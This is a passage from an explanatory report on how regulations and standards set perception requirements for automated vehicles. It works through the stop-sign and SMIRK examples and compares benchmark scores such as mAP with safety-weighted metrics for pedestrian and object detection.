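Both texts require a safety management system and a safety case to support the comparison with a competent and careful human driver. Neither text prescribes fixed test procedures, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An approval authority reviews the safety case under the regulation, and a designated assessor does so under the GTR. The draft GTR also sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for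 Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The comparison with a human driver is itself open to interpretation. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain how they apply it, without presuming that any one approach is better than the others.

The European Union has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a predefined route, and automated valet parking. An amended version applies from 24 March 2026. The original text comes unusually close to naming perception errors when it defines "operational safety" as the absence of unreasonable risk from, among other things, "false/missed detection" and conditions such as fog, rain and sunlight. Risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in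 comparable services and situations within the ODD. This standard looks less strict than the UN's, because manually driven vehicles include those with tired and drunk drivers.

The EU's AI Act affects vehicles only indirectly. It sets requirements for high-risk systems, including on data, transparency, accuracy and robustness, and a perception model that braking depends on would count as a safety component. But the Act exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules from most of its direct duties. Instead, the Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes rules for approving automated vehicles, and it decides what form they take there.

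In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a system for authorising self-driving vehicles. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles, which has to aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act itself specifies no detection distances or error rates. In 2025 the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027, so most of the system was not yet in place in late 2026.

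The United States does not require government approval before vehicles are sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can demand a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a project that examined how 81 of these standards apply to new designs, particularly those with an ADS. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published before the UN vote, NHTSA asked how the draft GTR might relate to future domestic action and whether it would conflict with US standards. The GTR does not change US law by itself. For now, the main federal checks on perception come after sale, through crash reports, investigations and recalls such as those at Waymo.

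China's mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Where the three properties appear

The EU's approval rules require robustness to weather through their definition of operational safety, though they do not use the term. They also list low sun that dazzles the cameras as a critical scenario for assessing an ADS. ISO 21448 does not cover attacks, which come under separate rules. Pavlitska (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, lists the automotive cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, alongside the safety standards as relevant to the limitations of neural networks.

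Safety documents require adequate performance throughout the ODD, but rarely domain generalisation as such. A manufacturer can meet this requirement with a model that generalises well, by recording data in every city it serves, or by leaving difficult places out of the ODD. A researcher would count only the first of these as a success.

The demand for explainability is the weakest. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) summarises a general technical report on AI in safety functions, which treats explainability as a risk factor to consider. Vehicle law mostly requires records and descriptions. The draft GTR requires a device that stores safety-related data for analysing events, and the EU's information form requires an outline of the software architecture. An investigator may learn from these that the car never registered a pedestrian, but probably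 not why the network missed her.

In the table, "other name" means that the document requires the same thing but doesn't use the researchers' term for it. The entries for the UN texts, Britain and the United States are interpretations of general duties.

| Document | Robustness | Domain generalisation | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Only against faults | No | Assumed: many of its checks need readable code |
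| ISO 21448 | Other name: triggering conditions | Other name: search for unknown hazardous scenarios | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Recommended; binding once in a requirement | Other name: input space and data duties | Recommended; binding once in a requirement |
| ISO/TS 5083, UL 4600 | Other name: safety case for the ODD | Other name: safety case for the ODD | Indirect: reviewers must be able to follow the argument |
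| UN regulation (not yet in force) and GTR No. 26 | Other name: at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Other name: the same duty, within the ODD | Indirect: safety case and data recording |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Other name: operational safety | Other name: scenarios across the ODD | Indirect: documentation of the system |
| EU AI Act | Outright, but only through vehicle law | Other name: data must suit the place of use; through vehicle law | Other name: transparency; through vehicle law |
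| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Other name: careful and competent driver | Other name: the same duty | No separate duty |
| US federal law | No advance demand; failure may be a defect | No advance demand; failure may be a defect | No; NHTSA can demand answers |

### Too thin, or rightly open?

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that the existing standards do not make this possible for Level 3 systems. *What's Really Different with AI* (2025) describes the same precondition. If the objection is right, a developer can use ISO 21448 to set a criterion for the whole car and ISO/PAS 8800 to work from a requirement on the detector, but has no agreed method for deriving that requirement from the criterion. Two manufacturers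 could then conform to both documents and accept very different miss rates.

The usual argument against fixed thresholds is that they would be premature. A tolerable miss rate depends on how well tracking and other sensors can make up for some misses, and on whether the misses are scattered or all involve the same pedestrian. A minimum benchmark score would be of little use for an end-to-end model that outputs no objects, and it could tie the rules to a method that researchers replace two years later. The association of US motor vehicle administrators, AAMVA (2026), supports the draft GTR's preference for performance-based over prescriptive requirements. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes the UN rules as the beginning of a framework that will evolve.

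This reply is convincing against one universal score for detectors, but less so against numbers for the whole vehicle in a narrow setting, because the law already contains some. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres for a system that works at up to 60 km/h. Regulators could set that figure because the original rule covered a single task on motorway-like roads without pedestrians or cyclists. City driving is far more varied, so a comparable list would be long and soon out of date. Under the UN texts, the manufacturer therefore chooses the figures, and much depends on whether the authority or assessor who reads the safety case has the expertise to challenge them.

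## Turning a hazard into a requirement that can be tested

The standards leave it to the developer to work out how often a detector may fail. Hawkins demonstrates how to do this with a camera-based traffic sign detector, where the hazard is that an automated vehicle drives past a stop sign. The vehicle is hypothetical, and the example omits some figures that a real developer would need, but it goes from the hazard to a test result, so a reader can check each step.

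### From missed signs to missed frames

The safety team first decides how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins does not give this number, so readers cannot check whether the later figures are strict enough. The team then estimates how many stop signs the vehicle will encounter in that distance, and uses both numbers to calculate the acceptable probability of missing any one sign.

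The detector gets many chances to find each sign. As the car approaches, the camera supplies a series of frames (single images), and the detector produces a separate result for each. The decision software collects these results until it has enough evidence to act. So the system's designer has to choose how many detections the software needs, and how far from the sign the car may be when it gets them. That distance depends on the car's top speed and on how well it brakes on a bad road. Hawkins arrives at these safety requirements:

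- The detector must find stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The limit on false detections is ambiguously worded. Read literally, it could forbid only a detector that reports a non-existent sign in more than 99% of frames. Hawkins presumably means that the detector must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames. At 10 frames a second, a detector that meets this limit could still report a non-existent sign every ten seconds on average. The decision software can discard an isolated false detection, but it will have difficulty when the detector misidentifies an advertising board as a stop sign in every frame.

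The limit on position is there because a sign may apply only to some of the traffic. If a sign is meant for vehicles leaving the motorway and the car places it over its own lane, the car may brake abruptly.

### What 95% of frames allows

Hawkins does not show the calculation behind the 80 metres, but an example can illustrate how much time that distance allows for detection. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h, starts braking after a 0.5-second delay and then slows at 6 metres per second squared. It covers about 7 metres during the delay and 16 while braking, so it needs 23 metres to stop. That leaves 57 of the 80 metres for detecting the sign. The car covers them in 4.1 seconds, which is about 41 frames at 10 frames a second.

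If every frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the detector would miss ten given frames in a row about once in 10 trillion approaches (0.05¹⁰), so the car would practically always detect the sign in time.

But consecutive frames show the same sign in the same light and from almost the same angle. If a branch hides half of the sign, the detector may miss it in all 41 frames. In the worst case, if each sign appears in the same number of frames, the detector could miss 5% of signs in every frame and still meet the 95% requirement. A car that encounters 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles (an invented figure) would then fail to detect five of them.

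Misses do cluster in practice. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, tested a pedestrian detector with automatic braking in CARLA, a driving simulator. The system consistently failed to detect children confidently enough to brake, while its detection of adults was comparatively stable. The experiments were small, with at most 25 runs per setting, but if the detector misses a child in one frame, it is clearly more likely than average to miss that child in the next.

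Counting frames also gives some signs more weight than others. A car that queues for 30 seconds in front of a stop sign records 300 extra frames of it. That sign then counts about as much as six signs that a car passes at a steady 50 km/h. A detector that does well at a few busy junctions can therefore meet the requirement despite missing several signs on quiet roads.

80 metres is enough only for certain speeds and kinds of braking. Hawkins wants the car to stop comfortably, but 6 metres per second squared is hard braking. The table shows the results under other assumptions, all with a delay of 0.5 seconds.

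| Speed | Braking | Distance needed to stop | Distance left out of 80 m | Frames left, at 10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 6 m/s² | 23 m | 57 m | 41 |
| 50 km/h | 3 m/s² | 39 m | 41 m | 29 |
| 70 km/h | 6 m/s² | 41 m | 39 m | 20 |
| 70 km/h | 3 m/s² | 73 m | 7 m | 4 |
| 100 km/h | 6 m/s² | 78 m | 2 m | Fewer than 1 |

If the manufacturer extends the ODD from town streets to fast rural roads, the same requirement becomes nearly useless. The requirement should therefore include the assumed speed and braking.

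The requirement should also count signs instead of frames. One possible wording is: "At up to 50 km/h on a dry road, the detector shall report a stop sign on the planned path in at least 6 of 12 consecutive frames before the car is within 30 metres of it. It may fail to do so for at most one sign in 5,000, in each of the listed weather and light conditions." Because the limit applies in each condition, developers can't average over them. The test then needs many different signs, whereas a per-frame test can get thousands of frames from a few. Developers can still use a per-frame figure as a training target because it is quick to measure, but meeting it is weak evidence that the car will stop.

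### Working back from a safety objective

The figures of 6 in 12 and one in 5,000 come from aviation. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives them for a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The paper calculates a limit on the detector from an acceptable failure rate for the system, a step missing from the stop-sign example.

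Pilots also watch for the signs, so the safety analysis rates a failed warning as minor. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure to its possible causes, divides this allowance among the system's parts. The detector's share is 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this because an average flight passes two signs, which leaves one failure in 5,000 taxi operations.

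The software confirms a sign if at least 6 of 12 images contain a detection, so it fails if 7 or more are misses. If each image has the same independent probability p of a miss, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed over i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result stays below one in 5,000 as long as p is below about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, which would give about one failure in 20,000. On this model, a detector that misses one image in ten is good enough, even though it misses twice as many as the stop-sign requirement allows. The result is sensitive to the choice of model. An earlier analysis of the same system used a different probability distribution and a threshold of 5 detections, and allowed a miss rate of 0.19.

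Pai concedes that the images in a sequence are not independent, but argues that the assumption of independence serves only to set the requirements, which developers must then verify on realistic sequences. This defence works for the limit of one failure in 5,000 taxi operations, because a test of whole sequences would reveal clustered misses. It is less convincing for the limit of 0.1 misses per image. Pai treats requirements based on random misses as the tolerable worst case, but clustered misses are worse. If the detector misses every image of a tenth of the signs and no other images, it meets the limit of 0.1, but the system fails at 500 times the permitted rate.

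The calculation also leaves out false detections, and Pai accepts that this makes the requirements too optimistic. Still, the method would be useful for cars because a team using it must write down the acceptable failure rate, the confirmation rule and the independence assumption, so an assessor can challenge each of them.

### Three physical requirements, one score

Developers need a measure they can compute from labelled images. Hawkins chooses mAP, which combines misses, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes. The detector must reach at least 0.90 for stop signs over stated ranges of conditions. These include four levels each of rain and fog, glare from several angles, bright and dark surroundings, signs with up to half their area hidden, and signs with minor or severe damage.

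A score of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector meets any of the three physical requirements. A detector that finds the stop sign in 90% of frames and never reports a sign that is not there scores 0.90 and passes, but it misses twice as many frames as the 95% requirement allows. The score also does not reliably indicate the number of false detections per frame, because it depends on how many images without signs the developers put in the test set.

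The position requirement is even harder to derive from mAP. The score uses intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. A box that is about 5% too wide and too high still has an IoU of 0.9. But if the car estimates distance from the sign's size in the image, this error makes a sign 80 metres away appear about 4 metres too near. To keep the error within 1.2 metres, the detector would need an IoU of about 0.97. At 0.5, a common threshold for counting a detection as correct, the error could reach 23 metres. A lidar or a map could supply a better distance, but the position requirement would then apply to the combined system and could not be tested with an image score.

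Hawkins recognises that developers must justify the mAP threshold. He suggests calculating distances from the images to show that an IoU too low for the mAP requirement also violates the position requirement. As worded, this would show that the mAP threshold is not needlessly strict. For safety, developers must show the reverse, that any detector with unacceptable position errors fails the mAP requirement. mAP is badly suited to this because it is an average, and a few large errors barely change it.

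The same author's earlier *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is more careful. It describes a University of York method for building the safety case of a learned component. The six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification of the model and its integration into the system. At each stage, the developers produce evidence and a written argument about what it supports.

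AMLAS separates component requirements from model requirements. For example, a component requirement might be that the detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. This requirement does not depend on any particular technology. The developers then translate it into model requirements, such as identifying people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and placing them within 5 pixels of their true position, whatever their pose.

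Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too much on one measure is likely to produce systems that pass their acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. They also point out that some errors are worse than others. A standard score treats misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph the same as misreading it as 70 mph, but the first error makes the car drive too slowly, while the second may make it drive dangerously fast.

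AMLAS also requires developers to validate the translation, either by expert review or by simulating a system that meets the model requirements. For the stop-sign example, engineers could program an artificial detector that only just reaches 0.90 and concentrates its misses on a few signs, then count how often the simulated car drives past a sign without stopping. This would expose the problem of the unseen signs before anyone trained a model.

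### German images for UK roads

The stop-sign example has five data requirements. The images must be "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's camera. The signs in them must be ones found on UK roads. Each box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. Every sign in the UK regulations must have the same number of samples, and the data must cover every viable combination of the listed conditions.

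The developers in the example use about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. The camera differs from the one on the car, but Hawkins considers its performance comparable, and the resolution is identical. The developers remove signs that UK drivers would not meet. The remaining data satisfies the requirement as worded, because it contains only UK signs, but it lacks the UK signs that are not found on German roads. British traffic also drives on the left, so signs tend to appear on the other side of the image. The example includes no requirement that the roads resemble British ones, so the developers can pass the data check without noticing the difference.

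The requirement for equal numbers has a similar weakness. The developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed limit signs. This makes the 43 classes more even in size, but the UK regulations define far more than 43 signs.

Covering every combination is probably the hardest requirement to meet. The listed conditions can combine in 1,728 ways, so 52,000 images spread evenly over these combinations and 43 classes would provide less than one image per class and combination. Some combinations will never occur on a real road, but ordinary driving produces mostly fair-weather images. In the example, too few images show heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic images. They use simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and check a random sample of the AI-generated images.

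People who did not develop the model then create the verification data, which include extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. They aim to show that the detector is at least as good as a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. They add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images, and the chosen model keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

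This result is useful for comparing models, but it is hard to relate to conditions on a road. Hawkins doesn't convert the haze level into visibility in metres or report how well human drivers do on the same images. The requirement doesn't give a figure for "high" fog either. If visibility falls to 60 metres, no camera can find a sign at 80 metres, and the car has to slow down or stop operating. At the end, Hawkins suggests that test results might lead the team to limit the system to a certain level of fog.

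### SMIRK, an open example

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to a complete system and published the software, the data and the safety case. SMIRK is a driver assistance system that brakes for pedestrians and exists only in a simulator. Its ODD is limited to single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who has to be upright. Even for this narrow ODD, AMLAS required 34 items of evidence.

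SMIRK's radar detects an object and computes the time to collision. When that time falls below 4 seconds, a detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and simple rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes with full force. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, which is consistent with the 80 metres in several of SMIRK's requirements.

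Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but false braking as much harder to control. A driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but cannot counteract a sudden full stop. The requirements therefore allow the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but limit false detections to a rate of 0.1% per image. The team chose the detector's confidence threshold, 0.448, to meet the false-detection limit with a margin. These limits assume that a driver is present. In a robotaxi, nobody would brake for a missed pedestrian, so a developer who copied the limits would accept a much greater risk.

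Another SMIRK requirement limits consecutive misses, which the stop-sign example does not. In 99% of five-image sequences, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. If misses were independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate would fail, because about 4% of sequences would contain two or more misses. It would need a miss rate of about 3% to pass. This requirement clearly improves on a per-frame limit. However, five images cover only half a second, and the permitted 1% of bad sequences could all show the same few people, so a detector could pass while missing one pedestrian in a hundred throughout the approach.

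The 93% accuracy requirement for SMIRK has a weak basis. Borg and colleagues took the figure from the example in the AMLAS guidance, which draws on earlier research about pedestrian crossings. They checked that it suited SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests, but did not derive it from an acceptable injury rate. A number can easily pass from one publication to the next in this way and come to look like an established standard.

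Their data requirements are more precise than those for the stop sign. They removed the word "sufficient" from borrowed requirements and specified, for instance, that the images must show crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. They trained the detector on three simulated adults and kept a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker for the final verification. They also planned separate results for groups such as children, running pedestrians and people partly outside the image.

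SMIRK also shows that a detection can fail an image metric and still lead to safe behaviour. Borg and colleagues counted a predicted box as correct only if its IoU was at least 0.5. One box had an IoU of 0.3 and so counted as a false detection, although it contained a pedestrian and braking would have been right. They therefore also specified tests of the whole system, which record whether the car hits the pedestrian and at what speed. From 2,430 combinations of conditions, they selected 25 scenarios with pedestrians that include every pair of conditions at least once. This keeps testing manageable, but the tests can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine.

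### Requirements that fall out of date

A requirement that suits a detector may no longer suit it after retraining or a change of camera. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, use the term "requirements debt" for the incomplete, inconsistent or outdated requirements that build up when teams postpone work on them. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers, mostly from the Swedish automotive industry, for about an hour each, and sorted more than 800 passages from the transcripts into themes.

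They describe several ways the debt builds up. In "semantic drift", the written requirements no longer match what the retrained model does. A validation backlog forms when software updates arrive faster than teams can test them. After a sensor upgrade, teams may postpone recalibrating the software that combines the sensors' data. Safety evidence can also lag behind new methods and standards. Because tests differ between countries, companies have to maintain several versions of the same requirements.

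Two interviewees treat averages very differently. A machine-learning engineer could accept a new version that does worse in one respect if a gain elsewhere justifies the loss. A solution architect said that his company estimates accuracy in every scenario and takes the worst result. A new version that finds more adults but fewer children might be acceptable to the engineer, but it would fail under the architect's rule if children are one of the scenarios.

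The study is evidence that practitioners recognise the problem, but it does not measure how common the debt is or connect it to crashes. Many of the published quotations describe only changing technology, and the researchers themselves often supply the conclusion that this creates debt. Saeeda and Abraham recommend keeping a register of overdue tests and compliance gaps, and linking requirements to specific versions of the data and the model. For the stop-sign detector, such a record would show that the 80-metre figure has to be recalculated when the top speed changes.

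Bennaceur and colleagues propose using failures to revise the requirements. After each failure, engineers ask whether to change the data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirement itself. When their detector missed children, they first tried a larger model. This raised the mAP from 0.47 to 0.55 but did not make the car safe, which still braked too late at short distances. They attribute the late braking to the larger model's slower processing, but it was only 1.6 milliseconds slower, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres in that time.

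Training on 1,000 additional images of children worked much better, reducing collisions from 100% to none in the scenarios that had failed in normal weather. In a separate experiment, the car braked gently once the detector's confidence reached 30% and fully above 85%, and it hit the child in 2 of 25 runs. The team then added limits on visibility, processing time and confidence to the requirements, and specified how hard the car must brake when the detector is uncertain.

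A team that revises requirements after a failure could make a failing detector pass by excluding whatever the detector misses. Bennaceur and colleagues therefore separate failures inside the intended ODD from those outside it, and leave the decision to people. They counted 50% fog as inside because a car could plausibly encounter it. It is also useful to check whether the car can enforce the new limit. For example, a car that can measure fog can avoid driving when the fog is thick, but it has no way to avoid encountering children.

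## Benchmark scores and measures of safety

In the stop-sign example, an mAP of 0.90 did not guarantee any of the three physical requirements. All the common benchmark scores have this problem because they count errors regardless of what those errors would make the car do. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed measures that give dangerous errors more weight. Many of these measures distinguish dangerous detectors from harmless ones, but few researchers have checked whether a better score means fewer collisions.

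### How the standard scores work

A scoring program compares the detector's boxes with the labelled reference boxes. For each pair it computes the intersection over union, as for the stop signs:

IoU = area that both boxes share / area that the two boxes cover together

For 3D boxes, volumes replace areas. If the IoU reaches a threshold, usually 0.5 or 0.7, the detection counts as correct, or a true positive (TP). A false detection is a false positive (FP) and a miss is a false negative (FN). Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give the usual formulas:

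Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported objects that exist, and recall is the share of existing objects that the detector reports. The F1 score combines them as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

A lower confidence threshold usually finds more pedestrians but adds false detections. Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds at once. It is the area under the curve of precision P against recall R for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over all N classes:

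AP = ∫ P(R) dR, for R from 0 to 1

mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + AP_N) / N

A car runs at one threshold, however, and two detectors with the same mAP can differ a lot there.

For segmentation, the intersection over union (IoU) of a class is TP / (TP + FP + FN), where each term is a count of pixels, and the mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over all classes. The number of pixels a person fills falls with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian at 10 metres covers about 25 times as many as one at 50 metres. A model that outlines the nearer pedestrian perfectly and misses the other still has an IoU of 25/26, or 0.96, for the two combined.

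Users of nuScenes, a driving data set from Boston and Singapore, also report the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, give it as

NDS = ½ · [mAP + mean of (1 − min(1, error))]

where the mean covers errors in position, size, heading, speed and other attributes of the objects that the detector found.

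| Score | What it averages away |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether a false detection is in the car's path, and how long it lasts |
| Recall | How far away and how fast the missed objects are, how long each miss lasts, and who is missed |
| IoU | Whether the box is too near or too far |
| mAP | All of the above, and how the detector does at the threshold the car uses |
| mIoU | How many people the pixels belong to |
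| NDS | The distance and speed of missed objects, since its speed error covers only detected ones |

IoU doesn't measure the direction of a box error, which matters for safety. If a detector places a 12-metre lorry 2 metres too far ahead, and the box is otherwise perfect, the IoU is 10/14, or 0.71, which passes even the stricter threshold. A box 2 metres too near has the same IoU, but only the first error makes the car brake too late. A pedestrian's box is perhaps 0.6 metres deep, so an error of 25 centimetres in either direction reduces the IoU to 0.41, and a useful detection counts as a miss. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a version of AP that rejects a detection if it places the object's nearest surface too far away by more than a set margin.

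### Two detectors with the same recall

A hypothetical test set contains 100 pedestrians, all recorded from a car travelling at 50 km/h. Ten of them are 25 metres ahead in the car's path, and the other 90 are 75 metres away on the pavement. Detector A misses 10 of the distant pedestrians, while detector B misses the 10 in the car's path. Neither produces false positives.

Both detectors have a recall of 90%, a precision of 100%, an F1 score of 0.95 and an AP of 0.90. (Some benchmarks approximate the area under the curve from 11 recall levels, which gives 0.91 for both.) But the car needs about 23 metres to stop, so with detector B it is about to hit people, while detector A's misses have no immediate effect.

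Recall is also the same whether misses are spread across many people or concentrated on one. The per-frame limit for stop signs had the same weakness. A detector that misses ten of 100 pedestrians has a recall of 90%, even if all ten are children.

Developers often respond by scoring subsets of pedestrians separately, such as those who are nearby or partly hidden. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) argues that the metrics used for these subsets still prevent an evaluation suited to the application, and proposes using image segmentation to fix this.

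### Weighting errors by distance and time

The simplest correction is to weight each pedestrian by the inverse of their distance from the vehicle. In the example, this gives a weighted recall of 92% for detector A and 75% for detector B. But ten people at a bus stop 25 metres away would count as much as ten people in the road at the same distance.

Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, in *From Evaluation to Verification*, abandon the average altogether. Their paper appeared at a CVPR workshop, whose proceedings page is CVF's *Safe Artificial Intelligence for Automated Driving* (2021). It defines the measure in two steps:

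IoUdist(d) = the lowest IoU of any pedestrian up to distance d

dIoU(δ) = the greatest distance d at which IoUdist(d) is still at least δ

The inputs are each pedestrian's distance and IoU. The team trained a segmentation network on images from the CARLA simulator and tested it on 486 daytime images with 1,196 pedestrians. The network missed no pedestrians within 54 metres for δ = 0.15, and none within 33 metres for δ = 0.5. An engineer can compare these distances directly with a car's stopping distance. A car braking hard from 50 km/h can stop within 33 metres, but from 70 km/h it needs 41 metres.

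A single pedestrian determines the result, so additional test images can shorten the distance but never lengthen it. A developer could therefore get a better figure by testing less. Even if all 1,196 pedestrians had been within 54 metres and independent of each other, detecting every one would show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate was below about 1 in 400. The measure also ignores where people are walking. A follow-up paper, *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2022), replaced distance with the worst threat that a pedestrian's possible movements could pose.

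A more elaborate measure comes from Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*. (An online copy from December 2025 makes it look newer than it is.) Its inputs are the detections, complete reference labels, and the speed and position of the car and every object. The calculation has four steps:

1. The base score is the average of two figures. The first is 1 minus the number of misses and false detections per true object, and the second is the mean IoU of the correct detections, with stricter demands on nearby objects. Tracking has a similar base score.
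2. The program predicts where the car and each object will be during the time the car needs to brake to a halt, plus 10%. If a missed object comes closer than a minimum safe distance, it counts as safety-critical.
3. From the likely impact speed and the type of road user, the program picks a factor of 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death. The lowest factor in each frame multiplies the base score.
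4. Late detection lowers the score further. A delay of up to 0.1 seconds costs nothing, and a delay as long as the braking time reduces the score to 0.

Volk and colleagues applied this to a scene from KITTI, raising the speeds so that a collision would follow. The detector found 5 of 9 objects and made no false detections, so its precision was 100%. One of the missed objects was a cyclist, and the safety score was 0. Detector B would also score 0 if its misses were likely to be fatal.

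In a larger comparison on KITTI, the detector Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). The 0.02 gap in safety scores has no error margin, so it is weak evidence that the ranking reverses. The score's scale is a bigger weakness, because Volk and colleagues set the factors by hand and nothing in accident data implies that a serious injury should halve a score. A third detector found only 14% of the objects in a simulated rural scene and scored 0.79, which counts as "very good" on their scale. They explain that the scene had just two objects, one of them too distant to matter.

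Gamerdinger and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier metric, now criticise it. They argue that detection time and collisions are too closely correlated to count separately, and that the test for relevance works poorly in critical situations. Their replacement uses the time to collision (TTC), the time until the paths of the car and the object meet at their current speeds. For vehicles, one component of an object's criticality is

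C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 · (TTC − 2.5)))

with TTC in seconds. C is almost 1 at one second and almost 0 at four. The program multiplies criticality by the likely severity of the injury, and the worst miss counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one.

Pedestrians can turn abruptly, so their criticality is based on a circle instead of the TTC. The circle's radius is the distance a pedestrian walks in four seconds, about 5 to 6 metres, and anyone closer to the car than that has a criticality of 1. As written, the radius does not depend on the car's speed. At 50 km/h, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead would be outside the circle, even though the car could no longer stop in time.

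The severity formulas also contain a value judgement that is easy to overlook. They come from accident statistics, in which older pedestrians are more likely to die. At an impact speed of 50 km/h, the published formulas assign a severity of 0.74 to failing to detect an 80-year-old and 0.50 to failing to detect an 8-year-old. A developer who optimised for this score would have less reason to fix failures to detect children than failures to detect older adults.

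To test the metric, the team chose 159 simulated scenarios that end in a collision and used artificial sensor models instead of real detectors. Mean recall was 0.95, but the mean safety score was 0.70 for objects and 0.55 with lane detection included. This confirms that the two kinds of score can diverge, but not that the safety score is right, because the detections were never used for driving. More recently, *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduced a labelled data set and another criticality metric, which focuses on uncertainty in how pedestrians and cyclists move.

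### Errors in metres per second

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express each error as a physical quantity instead of a score between 0 and 1. For a miss, they compute how hard the car would have to brake if it reacted at that moment, and keep the highest value during the miss. For an object that stands still or moves at constant speed, the formula is

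a = Δv² / (2 · (R − Δv · t))

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. With detector B, the car approaches people 25 metres ahead at 13.9 metres per second, so it would have to brake at 4.6 metres per second squared. If the miss lasts another half second, the figure rises to 6.9, and after a full second to 13.9, which is more than tyres can deliver on a dry road.

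Multiplying the average braking that a false detection would call for by its duration gives the speed the car would lose for no reason. In one recording, a false detection lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h. In another, a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds, but the required braking never exceeded 2.4 metres per second squared. On two public data sets, between 65% and 93% of the errors were below the thresholds for criticality.

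These figures are easy to interpret and keep misses separate from false detections. The main weakness is the filter that selects which objects could collide with the car. It uses only their possible movements and has no information about lanes or kerbs, so an oncoming car in its own lane can count as a threat. Kaul and colleagues recommend the measures for finding failures worth investigating, but not as a replacement for driving tests.

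In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) focus on badly placed boxes, such as one that places a lorry too far away. They score each matched box by multiplying the share of the object it covers from the car's viewpoint by the ratio of true to predicted distance. They cap the ratio at 1, so it does not penalise a box that is too near. They average the scores over all matched boxes and classes, then average the result with NDS to get NDS-USC.

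This is useful for comparing boxes, but it doesn't fully account for misses. A missed object has no matched box, so it affects the score only through NDS, which ignores the object's distance. Detectors A and B therefore get the same NDS-USC if they draw perfect boxes round everyone they find.

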